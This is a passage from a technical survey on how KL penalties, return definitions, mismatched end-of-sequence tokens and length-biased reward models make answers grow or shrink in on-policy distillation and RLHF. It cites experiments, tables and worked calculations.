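$$\sum_t \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[r(s_t,a)\big] \;+\; \sum_t R_{t+1}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t).$$

The first sum deals with the reward at the current token, which they computed exactly over the whole vocabulary to reduce noise. The second deals with everything after it, and this is where the preference for short answers arises. Their second change was to normalise this long-range return by length:

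$$R^{\text{norm}}_{t+1} = \frac{1}{T-t-1}\sum_{u=t+1}^{T} r_u.$$

At 0.1 nats of KL per token, the expected long-range return before normalisation is −20 with 200 tokens to go and −200 with 2,000. After normalisation, it is about −0.1 in both cases, so stopping keeps a small advantage that no longer grows with the length of the continuation.

The third change was to sample each token from a mixture of the two models, with 20% of the weight on the teacher. Without it, the student sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, to which the teacher still assigned high probability.

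They tested the changes by distilling a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 into one with 125 million parameters. The scores are Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer.

| Version | Validation set | Dolly test set |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 27.4 | 24.6 |
| Without length normalisation | 17.4 | 14.7 |
| Without teacher mixing | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| Without the single-step split | 27.0 | 23.7 |

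Removing length normalisation did the most damage. The table doesn't include lengths, but Gu and colleagues say that without normalisation or mixing, the students quickly learned to write repeated, short or meaningless strings. The KL from the teacher still fell in those runs, so the optimisation was working. Thinking Machines calls this KL "unhackable" because a low value always means the teacher would probably behave the same way. That is reasonable for a student close to its teacher, but a student that cannot get close may reach its lowest KL with a bad answer.

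Normalisation can also create an incentive to write more. If 100 tokens have an average log-ratio of −0.1 and the student adds 100 that average zero, the overall average improves to −0.05. Text that the teacher can predict completely, such as a repeated sentence, would have this effect.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Policy Distillation*, describe the summed return as having "an inherent length bias as well as high variance", and say that practitioners commonly use the immediate reward instead. In their method, a token's return is its own reward plus the mean reward of the tokens after it. They report that this discourages responses that are too short or too long. Their main accuracy comparison also changes the reward and reuses each batch for several updates, so it can't isolate the effect of the averaging.

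### Counting only the current token

Thinking Machines sets the discount factor to zero, so each token receives only its own reward. The company acknowledges that a higher discount factor is "more mathematically correct" but reports no improvement from using one. A discount factor of zero also lets training use unfinished answers, because a token's weight doesn't depend on what follows.

The expected update here is the same as for token-level K2 in the loss, even though the log-ratio is called a reward. It therefore leaves out the future terms, which is why *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns against calling it an unbiased estimate for whole answers.

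For length, the important omission is at EOS. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, prove that at any prefix, the full return pushes the EOS logit up by at least as much as the immediate reward does. The difference is

$$\pi(\text{EOS}\mid s)\; C(s),$$

where $C(s)$ is the KL that the student can expect to accumulate after the current token, averaged over its possible choices. Stopping contributes zero to this average. If the student stops with probability 0.3 and continuing leads to 10 nats of further KL, $C$ is 7 and the missing push is 2.1. If the student stops with probability 0.001, the missing push is only about 0.01.

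The proof compares two updates, so it doesn't imply that the immediate reward makes answers longer. Under that reward, a student that stops less often than its teacher still learns to stop more often. The difference between the updates also disappears as the student approaches the teacher, because there is less future KL to count.

Whether the future terms improve accuracy is less clear. *β-OPSD* (2026) compared the two kinds of weight in self-distillation, using the same target distribution for both. The return-to-go raised accuracy from 49.44% to 50.56% on AIME 2024, from 32.78% to 38.33% on AIME 2025, and from 13.06% to 16.67% on HMMT 2025. These gains conflict with Thinking Machines' experience. The comparison didn't measure length.

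### Answers that turn into loops

Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, trained students on mathematics problems with the immediate reward. They used three student–teacher pairs:

| Student | Teacher |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | OpenThinker3-7B |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |

At first, accuracy improved, and the share of training answers cut off by the token limit stayed around 50% for the smaller student and 23% for the larger one. Then, within about 30 steps, nearly all answers began to hit the limit, and the share with highly repetitive endings rose from almost zero to between 30% and 60%. Luo and colleagues counted an ending as repetitive if its last 10,000 characters could be compressed more than tenfold. The same change appeared on held-out problems, where accuracy dropped suddenly. This happened with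 all three pairs.

Repetitive tokens had larger advantages than ordinary tokens throughout training, but there were too few of them at first to matter. After the collapse, they made up roughly 30% of all tokens, and their average advantage was about 4 to 9 times that of the rest. On those figures, repetitive tokens would account for between 63% and 79% of the total advantage.

Luo and colleagues describe a feedback loop. When the student starts to repeat itself, the teacher assigns the next repetition a high probability, and the update makes the student more likely to repeat. Later answers contain more repetition, so repetition makes up a larger share of the next update.

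Repetitive tokens can have a positive average reward, even though the expected reward at any prefix is minus a KL and so cannot be positive. This is because the average over repetitive tokens includes only the cases where the student did repeat. Suppose the student has written the same line several times and gives the next repetition a probability of 0.90, while the teacher gives it 0.99. A token that continues the loop gets a reward of +0.10, and one that breaks out of it gets −2.30. The expected reward is −0.14, but both rewards make the student more likely to continue the loop. The teacher would probably not have started the loop, but the immediate reward depends only on how likely each model is to write the next token given the text so far.

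Using the full return doesn't necessarily prevent repetition. Once both models are almost certain of the next repetition, each further token adds almost no penalty, and Gu and colleagues saw repeated phrases with the full return too. Using only the immediate reward does remove one safeguard, because it doesn't penalize the token that starts a loop for the tokens that follow.

Luo and colleagues' remedy, Stable-OPD, has two parts. At each training step, the student learns from a complete, correct solution to every prompt through ordinary supervised training. The loss also includes the usual RLHF KL penalty, which keeps the student near its starting point and here counteracts runaway length. With both parts, truncation stayed moderate and repetition stayed near zero for one pair, while another drifted up slightly near the end of training.

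In a separate test with the 1.5-billion-parameter student, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 28.0% with plain distillation, 29.7% with the KL term added, and 35.7% with both the KL term and the solutions. The solutions therefore seem to matter more than the KL term. The test measured accuracy, not truncation, so some of the gain may come from the extra teaching the solutions provide.

### When teacher and student end answers differently

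A model's vocabulary can contain more than one token that ends an answer. A base model, trained only to continue text, typically uses an end-of-document token, while a chat model often uses an end-of-turn token. Yang and colleagues found that this difference can make a student's answers grow until they hit the length limit.

Their main experiment distilled Qwen3-4B, a chat model, into Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the immediate reward. Near the end of an answer, the student's stopping probability was mostly on the end-of-document token, while the teacher's was mostly on the end-of-turn token. The teacher could therefore give stopping a high probability and still give a very low probability to the token the student used to stop.

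Suppose the student and the teacher would each stop with probability 0.8, but the teacher puts 0.799 of that on its own EOS token and only 0.001 on the student's. When the student stops, it receives a reward of $\log(0.001/0.8)$, or −6.7, even though the teacher is just as likely to stop. The student can't easily learn to use the teacher's token instead, because it gave that token a probability of about $10^{-11}$ and so almost never sampled it. During training, the probability of the student's own EOS token fell from roughly 0.8 to near zero. Many answers reached the correct result early and then continued with repetitive or redundant text.

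Yang and colleagues compared four fixes:

| Fix | What changes | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared stopping set | The generation software stops at either token | Almost none |
| 2. Teacher-side mapping | The teacher's probability for all ending tokens moves to the student's token | Close to the teacher's length |
| 3. One stopping action | Training adds up each model's probabilities for all ending tokens and compares the totals | Similar to fix 2 |
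| 4. One allowed token | As in fix 2, and the student can no longer sample the other ending tokens | Similar to fix 2 |

The first fix fails because it leaves the reward unchanged, and the student still never samples the second token. The other three correct the reward. In the example above, fix 3 compares 0.8 with 0.8, so the reward for stopping is zero instead of −6.7.

Yang and colleagues also tested fix 3 on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. It greatly reduced the inflation, although the Llama student's answers stayed much longer than the teacher's. The two Gemma models list the same two ending tokens in their settings, but each puts its probability on a different one, so checking the settings would not reveal the mismatch.

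Xie and colleagues' reward would also shrink this penalty. They replace the teacher with a mixture of teacher and student, which gives a reward of $\log(\alpha\rho + 1 - \alpha)$, where $\rho$ is the teacher's probability divided by the student's and $\alpha$ is the teacher's share of the mixture. With $\alpha = 0.1$, no token's reward can fall below −0.105, so the −6.7 in the example becomes about −0.1. They introduced this limit to stabilise training in general. But they too distilled post-trained Qwen3 models into Qwen3 base models, so some of their improvement over ordinary distillation may have come from a smaller penalty on EOS.

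### Inflation that remains after the fix

Even with corrected EOS tokens, answers in all three model families grew longer early in training and then became shorter. Yang and colleagues suggest that the missing push towards EOS contributed to the growth, since the future KL is largest before the student has learned much from the teacher. This explanation fits the timing, but they did not test it by training with the full return.

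Yang and colleagues used K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from several stages of its training. The final version was the teacher, and earlier checkpoints were the students. Students from the middle and late stages already ended answers with the same token as the teacher, and their answer lengths stayed stable without any fix. A student from the earliest of these stages ended answers with a different token, but it gave the teacher's token enough probability to sample it sometimes, and it learned to use that token instead.

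After a plateau, this student's answers grew longer again. Its probability of stopping approached zero, and almost every answer hit the limit. The same thing happened more gradually with fix 3, so a mismatch between EOS tokens can't be the whole cause.

The mismatch also doesn't readily explain the collapse that Luo and colleagues saw. A mismatch should penalise EOS from the start, but their student models had supervised training before distillation and behaved well for some time before the sudden change.

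In *SimpleOPD*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) found that plain distillation from a teacher called SU-01 made students' answers longer, more repetitive and more likely to be cut off. SU-01 can reason for more than 100,000 tokens on a hard olympiad problem, while the students they studied most closely were limited to 32,000 tokens in training. Part of the added length is ordinary imitation, because a student that copies such a teacher should write more. The teacher's signal also repeatedly discouraged the tokens that end the reasoning and the answer.

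He and colleagues first masked those tokens, so the student received no reward or penalty for choosing them. Truncation fell for a while but rose sharply again later in training. The mask removes only part of the pressure against EOS, because raising the probability of other tokens also lowers the probability of EOS. If the student stops with probability 0.5 and the teacher with probability 0.1, the expected push on the EOS logit is −0.55 without the mask and −0.15 with it.

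Adding a KL loss towards the initial student, with a coefficient of 0.5, nearly eliminated truncation. On ProofBench, a set of mathematical proof problems, one student scored 21.7 before distillation, 38.1 after distillation with masking, 38.5 with the KL loss and 44.5 with both. The KL loss controlled length while still letting the student learn, but it limits how closely the student can imitate a teacher with much longer answers.

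### Future costs and the score for EOS

We can combine the two influences on length in the earlier example. The student and teacher both stop with probability 0.8, and continuing would add 5 nats of KL. The table shows which choice gets more weight, and how much more.

| Weight on each token | Both models use the same EOS token | The models use different EOS tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | Neither | Continuing, by 6.7 |
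| Full return | Stopping, by 5 | Continuing, by 1.7 |

At this prefix, the student already stops exactly as often as the teacher, so any push distorts the teacher's behaviour. If continuing led to more than 6.7 nats of KL, the full return would favour stopping even with different EOS tokens. This is how the same reward can produce empty answers in *MiniLLM* and endless ones in the experiments of Yang and colleagues.

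Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, provides some evidence from long reasoning. The student was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved programming problems. Ma used the weight

$$A_t = r_t + \lambda\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the future counts and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The token that ends the reasoning received no reward or penalty, so its own score could not have caused the changes in length.

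With the return included, training with two stronger teachers that were quite different from the student cut its median reasoning from between 56,000 and 63,000 tokens to about 1,500 within six updates, and its score fell from 7.10 to below 4. With a third teacher, a copy of the student already improved through reinforcement learning, median reasoning stayed between 37,000 and 63,000 tokens and the score rose to 13.55. We would expect this pattern from the full return, because a close teacher leaves less future KL to avoid. In a separate run without the return, a student trained with one of the distant teachers still used a median of 51,000 tokens, though it also scored worse than before training.

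Another comparison held the teacher and the starting student fixed. Ma first trained the student on example solutions from Flash, one of the stronger teachers, and then distilled from Flash. Before distillation, the student reached its limit of 98,304 reasoning tokens in 23.6% of attempts. This rose to about 72% with the immediate reward and to 54–57% in three runs with the return. The return used $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9999$, so the later tokens together counted for at most about 100 times as much as the current one. Even this reduced return led to shorter answers than the immediate reward, but they were still much longer than before distillation.

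Flash therefore shortened the original student's reasoning and lengthened that of the student trained on Flash's solutions. Both runs included the return. The two recipes also differed in other ways, including how many parameters they updated, so the students' starting points may not fully explain the opposite results. Before training, Ma tried to predict whether reasoning would get shorter or longer, using the probability that each teacher would stop reasoning at points where the student had already drafted its program. The prediction was right for only one of four runs.

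## How does the KL penalty interact with a reward model that prefers long answers?

In RLHF, unlike in distillation, the log-ratio competes with a score from a reward model. Many reward models give longer answers higher scores, while a KL penalty in the reward subtracts from the total for the extra tokens. At commonly used coefficients, the gain in score has often been larger than the penalty, and answers have grown longer. A higher coefficient can keep answers shorter, but it also limits what else the policy learns.

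### Why reward models favour length

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues studied three preference datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply. The last column below gives the average correlation between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

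| Data | How often the longer answer is the preferred one | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The preference data have only a slight bias toward longer answers, but the reward model's scores correlate strongly with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair. Its confidence stayed low on most pairs. When it was confident, it usually ranked the longer answer higher, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the longer answer was worse. Length seems to be an easy pattern to learn from data that are otherwise hard to learn from.

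Balancing the data by length did not reliably fix the reward model's preference for long answers. It removed the correlation between length and reward on Stack and WebGPT, but the reward model's accuracy was 61.9% on Stack and fell to 52.6% on WebGPT, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation only fell to 0.62. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) still describes length bias as a recurring example of a spurious pattern in learned rewards.

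### The gain and the cost of one more token

Suppose each extra token raises the score by $g$ and adds $d$ nats of drift from the reference model. One more token then changes the penalised reward by $g - \beta d$, so lengthening pays as long as

$$g > \beta d.$$

In the earlier example with fixed drift, the best policy multiplied the reference's probability of each length $n$ by $e^{-dn}$. With a length-biased reward the factor becomes

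$$e^{(g/\beta - d)\,n}.$$

In that example $\beta$ cancelled because all lengths scored the same. Here $\beta$ divides the gain but not the drift, so a larger $\beta$ reduces the effect of the reward model's preference for long answers even if extra tokens add no drift.

The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$, so a coefficient of 0.04 can constrain the policy tightly with one reward model and loosely with another.

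In the WebGPT runs in *A Long Way to Go*, PPO with $\beta = 0.04$ raised the average reward from −0.45 to 0.25 and the average length from 100 to 230 tokens. The following calculation from those figures is an illustration, not a finding of the paper. The reward rose by 0.70 over 130 added tokens, or about 0.0054 per token. To cancel that gain, drift would have to exceed about 0.13 nats per token at $\beta = 0.04$, or 0.045 at $\beta = 0.12$.

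The calculation treats the whole gain as due to length, which is roughly right for WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues compared answers from before and after PPO within the same 20-token band of length. Improvement within bands accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, but 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, so the calculation would be less reliable for those two.

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, measured drift in a fairly similar set-up. Both groups trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO and LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the checkpoints with the highest win rates had drifted by about 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token. With drift in that range, the KL penalty would be too small to cancel the WebGPT gain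 at $\beta = 0.04$ but large enough at $\beta = 0.12$. This is only a rough guide, because the reward models differ and a policy trained at $\beta = 0.12$ would probably drift less.

The average also obscures a decline in the gain per token as answers get longer. At $\beta = 0.12$, PPO reached a reward of −0.06 at 120 tokens. If both runs lie on one curve, the first 20 extra tokens added about 0.020 each to the reward and the next 110 added only 0.003 each. (Another table in the paper gives different total gains, which would make these figures 0.010 and 0.006.) When the gain declines, the policy should lengthen its answers only until the next token adds no more than $\beta d$.

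### Tripling the coefficient

Singhal and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.12, expecting that a policy kept closer to its starting point would also stay closer to its original output length. Training did not converge at larger values. The last column shows how often language models simulating annotators preferred each model's answers to those of the policy trained at 0.04.

| Data | Model | Average length | Reward | Preference |
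|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Before PPO | 100 | −0.45 | 42% |
| | $\beta = 0.04$ | 230 | 0.25 | 50% |
| | $\beta = 0.12$ | 120 | −0.06 | 45% |
| Stack | Before PPO | 203 | 0.05 | 42% |
| | $\beta = 0.04$ | 257 | 0.74 | 50% |
| | $\beta = 0.12$ | 250 | 0.30 | 45% |
| RLCD | Before PPO | 59 | 4.4 | 37% |
| | $\beta = 0.04$ | 94 | 5.50 | 50% |
| | $\beta = 0.12$ | 97 | 5.20 | 43% |

The stronger penalty clearly shortened answers only on WebGPT. On RLCD, answers were slightly longer with the stronger penalty. On Stack, a length cap hides most of any difference: the test stopped every answer at 256 tokens, and the average was 257, so practically all of them reached the limit. The paper notes that the Stack policy tends to write "unboundedly long outputs" after PPO.

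A length cap affects the WebGPT result too. PPO training limited answers to 156 tokens, while the test allowed 256. The average of 230 is therefore longer than any answer the reward model scored during training. The policy probably learned not to stop before 156 tokens and then kept going at test time. If so, training did not reward all of the 130 extra tokens.

The stronger penalty lowered the reward on all three datasets and erased more than half of PPO's gain in preference. The annotators may also favour long answers, but that cannot explain the loss on RLCD, where length hardly changed.

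Singhal and colleagues concluded that the reward model is the main source of the growth in length. None of their changes to PPO brought answers back to the starting length, but training the reward model on length-balanced Stack data did. Those answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO, and annotators preferred them to standard PPO's 57% of the time. They also tested a reward model for harmlessness, whose scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. PPO with that reward model had not lengthened answers by the time it converged.

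### Why a higher coefficient does not isolate a per-token cost

It is tempting to read the WebGPT result as evidence that the KL penalty charges for each token. But a higher $\beta$ would shorten answers even without such a charge. Suppose the reference model's lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 30, and each extra token earns the WebGPT average of 0.0054. The formula above then gives these average lengths for the best policy:

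| $\beta$ | No drift per token | 0.03 nats of drift per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 221 | 194 |
| 0.12 | 140 | 113 |

Tripling $\beta$ shortens answers by 81 tokens in both columns. The drift shortens answers by the same amount at either coefficient, so the 81-token difference comes entirely from the weaker pull of the reward. In real training, a higher $\beta$ would also reduce the drift, so the run with the higher $\beta$ might even have the smaller per-token effect.

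A stronger penalty also slows all movement away from the reference model, and Singhal and colleagues generally trained for only 150 to 200 steps. A policy can take a long time to get near its optimum, even when its outputs are short. Ziegler and colleagues trained policies to write 24-token continuations and compared their reward with an estimate of the best reward available at each KL. After two million samples there was still a significant gap, which more training mostly closed.

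To isolate the penalty that each extra token adds, an experiment would need two runs that restrain drift equally at every prefix, only one of which also penalizes a token for the drift that comes after it. One run could use K1 in the reward with the full return, and the other could use token-level K2 in the loss. The experimenter would choose the two coefficients so that both policies end up with the same drift per token, use the same reward model and a token limit that few answers reach, and compare answer lengths over several seeds.

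A simpler control experiment keeps the penalty in the reward and adds its running average back at every token, much as Yu and colleagues did with the entropy reward in robot control. A token with average drift would then have no net penalty, but a token with more drift than average would still lower the reward. If answers were still far shorter at $\beta = 0.12$ than at 0.04, the penalty for extra tokens could not be the main reason. Singhal and colleagues ran neither control experiment.

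### Length as the only reward

They did run a test that removes quality from the reward altogether. The reward was

$$1 - \left|\frac{n}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $n$ is the answer's length and $L$ a target. It rises by $1/L$ with each token up to the target and then falls at the same rate. Singhal and colleagues trained one policy with the KL penalty and one without it. The preference figures compare each policy with the model before PPO.

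| Data | Length before PPO | Target | With KL | Without KL | Preference with KL | Preference without KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 156 | 118 | 167 | 56% | 53% |
| Stack | 203 | 250 | 252 | 248 | 59% | 58% |
| RLCD | 59 | 120 | 98 | 163 | 64% | 51% |

The penalty made a large difference on WebGPT and RLCD. Without it, the policies went past their target lengths, where further tokens reduce the reward. It made no difference on Stack, where the target length was close to both the starting length and the cap.

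The gain per token is known exactly here ($1/156$, or 0.0064, on WebGPT), so we can compare the result with the theory. With $\beta = 0.04$ and the bell curve from the previous table, the unrestricted optimum would average about 150 tokens, but the trained policy averaged 118. Fixed drift would have to be about 0.14 nats per token to explain the shortfall, which is above the range that Sun and colleagues found in their best checkpoints. Some of the shortfall is therefore probably because training had not reached the optimum, although the estimate depends on the assumed spread of lengths.

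On RLCD, the policy with the KL penalty wrote much shorter answers, yet annotators preferred it 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the policy without the penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive filler would drift far from the reference model, so the KL penalty may have pushed the policy to reach the target with more descriptive text.

### Removing the penalty

Sun and colleagues removed the KL penalty from PPO with a real reward model. They usually applied the penalty in the reward, with a coefficient of 0.02. Without it, the policy's win rate against an OpenAI model was 48.2%, compared with 46.7% with the ordinary K1 penalty, so removing it did no harm by this measure. They suspect that LoRA already limits drift by freezing most parameters, but they lacked the hardware to test this by training all the parameters.

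They also asked the models for biographies of 183 people and counted the tokens:

| Model | Average length |
|---|---|
| Before PPO | 121 |
| LoRA, KL penalty | 171 |
| LoRA, Jensen–Shannon penalty | 199 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 218 |
| All parameters trained, KL penalty | 248 |

With LoRA, the KL penalty roughly halved the growth in length, from 96 extra tokens to 50. But the longest answers came from the public AlpacaFarm checkpoint, which was also trained with a KL penalty. That checkpoint differs from the LoRA runs in more than the number of trained parameters, so the table doesn't show how much LoRA itself limits length.

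On the main evaluation prompts, response length rose until about step 100 and then levelled off or fell in most runs, while drift kept increasing. Length may have stopped rising because longer answers no longer earned higher scores. At step 180, the policy without a penalty had about six times the KL of the one with the standard penalty.

AlpacaFarm's penalty replaces every negative log-ratio with zero. The LoRA run in the table probably did the same, since Sun and colleagues call it the most comparable configuration. This clamping raises the average penalty per token, from 0.03 to 0.12 in the earlier three-token example with plain sampling. Negative terms also no longer offset positive ones, so two answers with the same total log-ratio can have different penalties. A clamped penalty is therefore closer to a true length penalty than K1 is.

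The penalty mattered much more in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), where Shen, Zheng and colleagues trained summarisation policies with $\beta$ at 0.05 and at zero. Average output length was 51 with the penalty and 220 without it. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries, with win rates of 58% and 42%. Summaries are supposed to be short, so here the penalty helped preserve the brevity that the task requires.

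The same coefficient, $\beta = 0.05$, did not prevent length growth in conversation. With an ordinary reward model, the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model became about 35% longer on two test sets. Shen and colleagues then kept the coefficient fixed but used a reward model trained to separate quality from length, and growth fell to about 15%. This again suggests that the reward model has the larger influence.

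In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) varied $\beta$ together with other PPO settings and plotted each policy's win score against its length. A larger $\beta$ prevented excessive growth in length, but the policy stayed closer to its starting point and its win score fell. $\beta$ had only a marginal effect when they clipped the reward model's score at a maximum. This fits the balance described above, because once an answer's score reaches the maximum, extra tokens can't raise it further and there is no gain for the penalty to offset. Clipping needed careful tuning, however, because a low maximum also removes the reward for better answers.

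### A target for the total KL

Instead of fixing $\beta$, a designer can fix the amount of drift and let $\beta$ adjust. The controller of Ziegler and colleagues, mentioned earlier, does this after each batch. It takes the gap between the measured KL, $K$, and the target, $K_0$, as a fraction of the target, and limits that fraction to 0.2 in either direction:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \quad \text{where } e = \max\big(-0.2,\ \min(0.2,\ K/K_0 - 1)\big).$$

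$\beta$ rises when the KL is above the target and falls when the KL is below it. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements this, with a setting for how quickly $\beta$ adjusts.

The KL in this formula is the total for a whole answer. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 and 10 nats in their 24-token style tasks, so the 10-nat target was equivalent to 0.42 nats per token. For summaries, they used fixed KL coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03 instead of the controller, so their experiments don't show how the controller behaves when the policy can change the length of its answers.

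When length can vary, longer answers reach a target on total KL with less KL per token. Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy meets it by writing 120 tokens at 0.05 nats each. If a length-biased reward model then doubles the length and the KL per token stays the same, the total rises to 12 nats. The controller raises $\beta$ by 2% per update until the total is back at 6 nats. At that rate, $\beta$ doubles after 35 updates and grows tenfold after about 116.

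The policy can get back to 6 nats by returning to 120 tokens, or by keeping 240 tokens and halving its drift per token. Either change meets the controller's target, so the controller limits length only if the policy cannot easily reduce its drift per token. The controller also adjusts $\beta$ based on the batch average, so a higher $\beta$ penalizes drift more heavily in short answers as well as long ones.

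If answers become shorter instead, the total KL falls below the target, $\beta$ drops, and the policy can drift further at each token. If faulty sampling makes the logged KL negative, $\beta$ falls by 2% at every update, which gradually removes the per-token reward described earlier. If the target were on the average KL per token, doubling the length at constant drift per token would leave $\beta$ unchanged.

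The controller can also react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run whose adaptive KL coefficient started at 0.05 and whose reward began to fall midway through training. The paper attributes the fall to the KL term, which grew until it dominated the reward because the policy had already moved far from the original model. The ablation reports reward and KL but not length, so it is unclear whether longer answers contributed to the growing KL.

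### Recent runs

Newer reward models have not removed the problem. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 chat models for 400 steps with standard GRPO and Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model from 2025. Average length at least doubled on both of their chat benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Length before | Length after | Score before | Score after |
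|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,171 | 2,343 | 77.2 | 90.6 |
| 8 billion parameters, AlpacaEval | 778 | 1,670 | 50.2 | 53.5 |
| 4 billion parameters, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,139 | 2,374 | 66.6 | 85.8 |
| 4 billion parameters, AlpacaEval | 737 | 1,993 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

On AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, the larger model improved a little and the smaller one got worse. The Arena-Hard-Auto scores don't correct for length, so much of the apparent improvement there may be due to longer answers.

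These runs did have a KL term, but its coefficient was only 0.001, and it was in the loss, where it doesn't penalize a token for later drift. Even in the reward, such a small coefficient would have had little effect. At 0.05 nats per token, the 1,172 extra tokens in the first row would add 59 nats of KL, for a penalty of 0.059, whereas GRPO scales the rewards in each group to a standard deviation of 1.

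Li and colleagues also passed the reward model's score through a sigmoid function, which flattens out at high scores. By the earlier argument about clipping, this should have reduced the reward for length as answers improved, but length grew throughout training. GRPO's normalisation may be the reason. It scales small score differences back up, so a long answer can keep a sizeable advantage over a short one even when both are on the flat part of the curve.

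The GR³ method multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as an answer gets longer relative to others in its group. With the same KL coefficient, this change to the reward removed nearly all the growth in length, and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 1,178 tokens on Arena-Hard-Auto and scored 92.8.

Lamparth and colleagues used the same reward model with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a larger $\beta$ of 0.02. To shorten responses, they subtracted either 0.04 or 0.08 from the reward for each token. In their objective as written, a KL penalty would subtract 0.04 per token only if the policy drifted by 2 nats per token, many times the drift in Sun and colleagues' best checkpoints. At that coefficient, a KL penalty is a very weak substitute for an explicit length penalty.

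Both of these 2026 papers kept $\beta$ fixed while they changed the length term, so they don't show what a stronger KL penalty would have done. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning* compares entropy-reward training with and without a KL term. By the end of training, responses were about 8,100 tokens long without the term and about 1,038 with a coefficient of 0.005, at similar accuracy. But those runs had no reward model, so they don't show how large $\beta$ must be to offset a reward model's preference for long answers.

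## How can an unwanted length incentive be measured and removed?

Answers may get longer or shorter because of the reward, the KL penalty, the entropy bonus, or a fault in sampling or averaging. The average length alone doesn't show which is responsible. A few other measurements can narrow down the cause, and most of them use log probabilities that training already computes.

### Summed KL and KL per token

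Lambert's example code for measuring KL returns one number per answer, the sum of its log-ratios. That number can double for two reasons, as these invented runs show.

| Run | Step | Average length | Summed KL (nats) | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 4 | 0.02 |
| A | 500 | 400 | 8 | 0.02 |
| B | 100 | 200 | 4 | 0.02 |
| B | 500 | 200 | 8 | 0.04 |

A log of summed KL alone can't distinguish longer outputs from greater drift per token. The sum doubles if the policy writes twice as much with the same drift per token, or if the length stays the same and the drift per token doubles.

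The KL per token is the batch's total KL divided by its total number of tokens. Averaging each answer's ratio instead gives short answers too much weight. If two answers have 1 nat of KL each, one over 10 tokens and the other over 990, dividing the totals gives 0.002 nats per token, while averaging the ratios gives about 0.05.

Plotting each answer's summed KL against its length also helps. The slope estimates how much KL each extra token adds, which matters more for length than the average KL per token. In the earlier example, where the first 50 tokens add 1 nat in total and each later token adds 0.001 nats, a 200-token answer averages 0.0058 nats per token, almost six times the slope.

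A flat plot doesn't rule out a length effect, however. In the example with answers of 100 or 200 tokens, the KL penalty cut the long answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.27, yet both lengths ended up with a total log-ratio of 1.38. Splitting each log-ratio into two parts reveals the effect. If $e$ and $e_{\text{ref}}$ are the two models' probabilities of EOS at a prefix, then for any token except EOS

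$$\ell_t = \underbrace{\log\frac{1-e}{1-e_{\text{ref}}}}_{\text{decision to continue}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)/(1-e)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)/(1-e_{\text{ref}})}}_{\text{choice of token}}.$$

In that example, the token choices add up to 1 nat for the short answer and 2 nats for the long one, so they increase by 0.01 nats per token, which is the slope that caused the shift. The stopping decisions add +0.38 nats to the short answer and −0.62 to the long one, so both total 1.38 nats.

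The same logs can be used to roughly compare the KL penalty with the reward. After sampling several answers to each prompt, one can fit the score against length, and $\beta$ times the token-choice part against length, separately for each prompt. The two slopes estimate $g$ and $\beta d$ in the earlier condition for training to favor longer answers. If prompts were pooled, the slopes would also reflect that some questions need longer answers.

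### EOS and the length limit

The policy's own prefixes change during training, so its average EOS probability can change even if it would still stop in the same places. A fixed test set avoids this. Take a few hundred answers from the reference model and compute the policy's EOS probability along them at every checkpoint, keeping the places where the reference stopped separate from all the others. (If the vocabulary has several ending tokens, add up their probabilities.)

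Small changes in the EOS probability in the middle of an answer can greatly change how often answers end early. If the probability is 0.0001 at each of 200 prefixes, 2% of answers end early. Raising it to 0.01 increases that to 87%.

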